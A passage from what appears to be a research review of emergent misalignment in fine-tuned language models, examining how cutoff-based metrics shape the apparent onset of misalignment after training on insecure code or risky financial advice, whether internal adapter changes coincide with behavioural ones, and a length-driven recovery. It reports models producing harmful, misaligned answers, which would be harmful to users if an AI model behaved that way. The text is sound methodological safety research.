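| 6 | 15 | 84% | 99% |

The mean falls by 15 points from each checkpoint to the next, but with a cutoff of 30 almost nothing seems to happen until the fourth checkpoint. Raising the cutoff to 50 moves the apparent onset earlier. The steepness depends more on the spread of the scores. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the share below 30 would go from 0.1 per cent at checkpoint 4 to 99.9 per cent at checkpoint 6.

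Real scores may instead fall into two groups, with most answers harmless and a few extremely harmful. The mean and the share below the cutoff would then change together. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o results lie between these cases. After training on insecure code, 7.5 per cent of answers scored below the cutoff of 30, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code, and the mean was 84.1 instead of 95.7. Even if every answer below the cutoff scored zero, the rest would average only 90.9, about 5 points below the secure model's mean. Part of the difference in means therefore comes from lower scores above the cutoff, which don't affect the share of misaligned answers.

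Schreiber and Goldstein found that the mean score and a cutoff of 3 out of 10 agreed in all 23 runs on whether a model had become misaligned. This supports their classification of the final models but doesn't show that both metrics would give the same onset or steepness. The coherence rule can also create a jump if harmful answers that were already present become coherent enough to count. Plotting the coherence and misalignment scores separately would reveal this.

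### Whether internal and behavioural changes coincide

Turner and colleagues also looked for an abrupt change inside the model. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix called an adapter. Their simplest adapter was the product of two vectors, so they could follow its direction through training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the result as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and repeated the measurement. For a vector v they calculated the cosine similarity

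cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

which is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself.

This number can rise even if the vector does not turn. Suppose that over five steps the vector moves a distance d in a constant direction, plus random movement of typical size σ. The cosine is then about −d² / (d² + σ²). It is −0.5 when d and σ are equal, and it rises to −0.1 if learning slows until σ is three times d. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements to limit this problem.

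Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and saw a spike near step 200, but it didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases of training, the cosine went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't reliably mark the onset of misalignment. However, the behavioural scores they cite for this comparison come from a run with a much larger adapter. They also saved the adapter every five steps but describe testing behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint. Taken literally, that means one test every 125 steps, which is too infrequent to time a change near step 200. However, they also report a behavioural result from step 5 of a later phase.

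"Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs" (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) divided the change in a model's behaviour during fine-tuning into different aspects. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A measure of how fast the whole model is changing would then mostly reflect style, as in the example with greetings. It could peak well before the change in alignment, even if both were real.

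Rao and colleagues also found a sudden recovery that came largely from the lengths of the answers in the training data. After the model had become misaligned, training on about 40 examples of good financial advice sharply reduced its misaligned answers, and training on bad advice again did not bring them back. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again.
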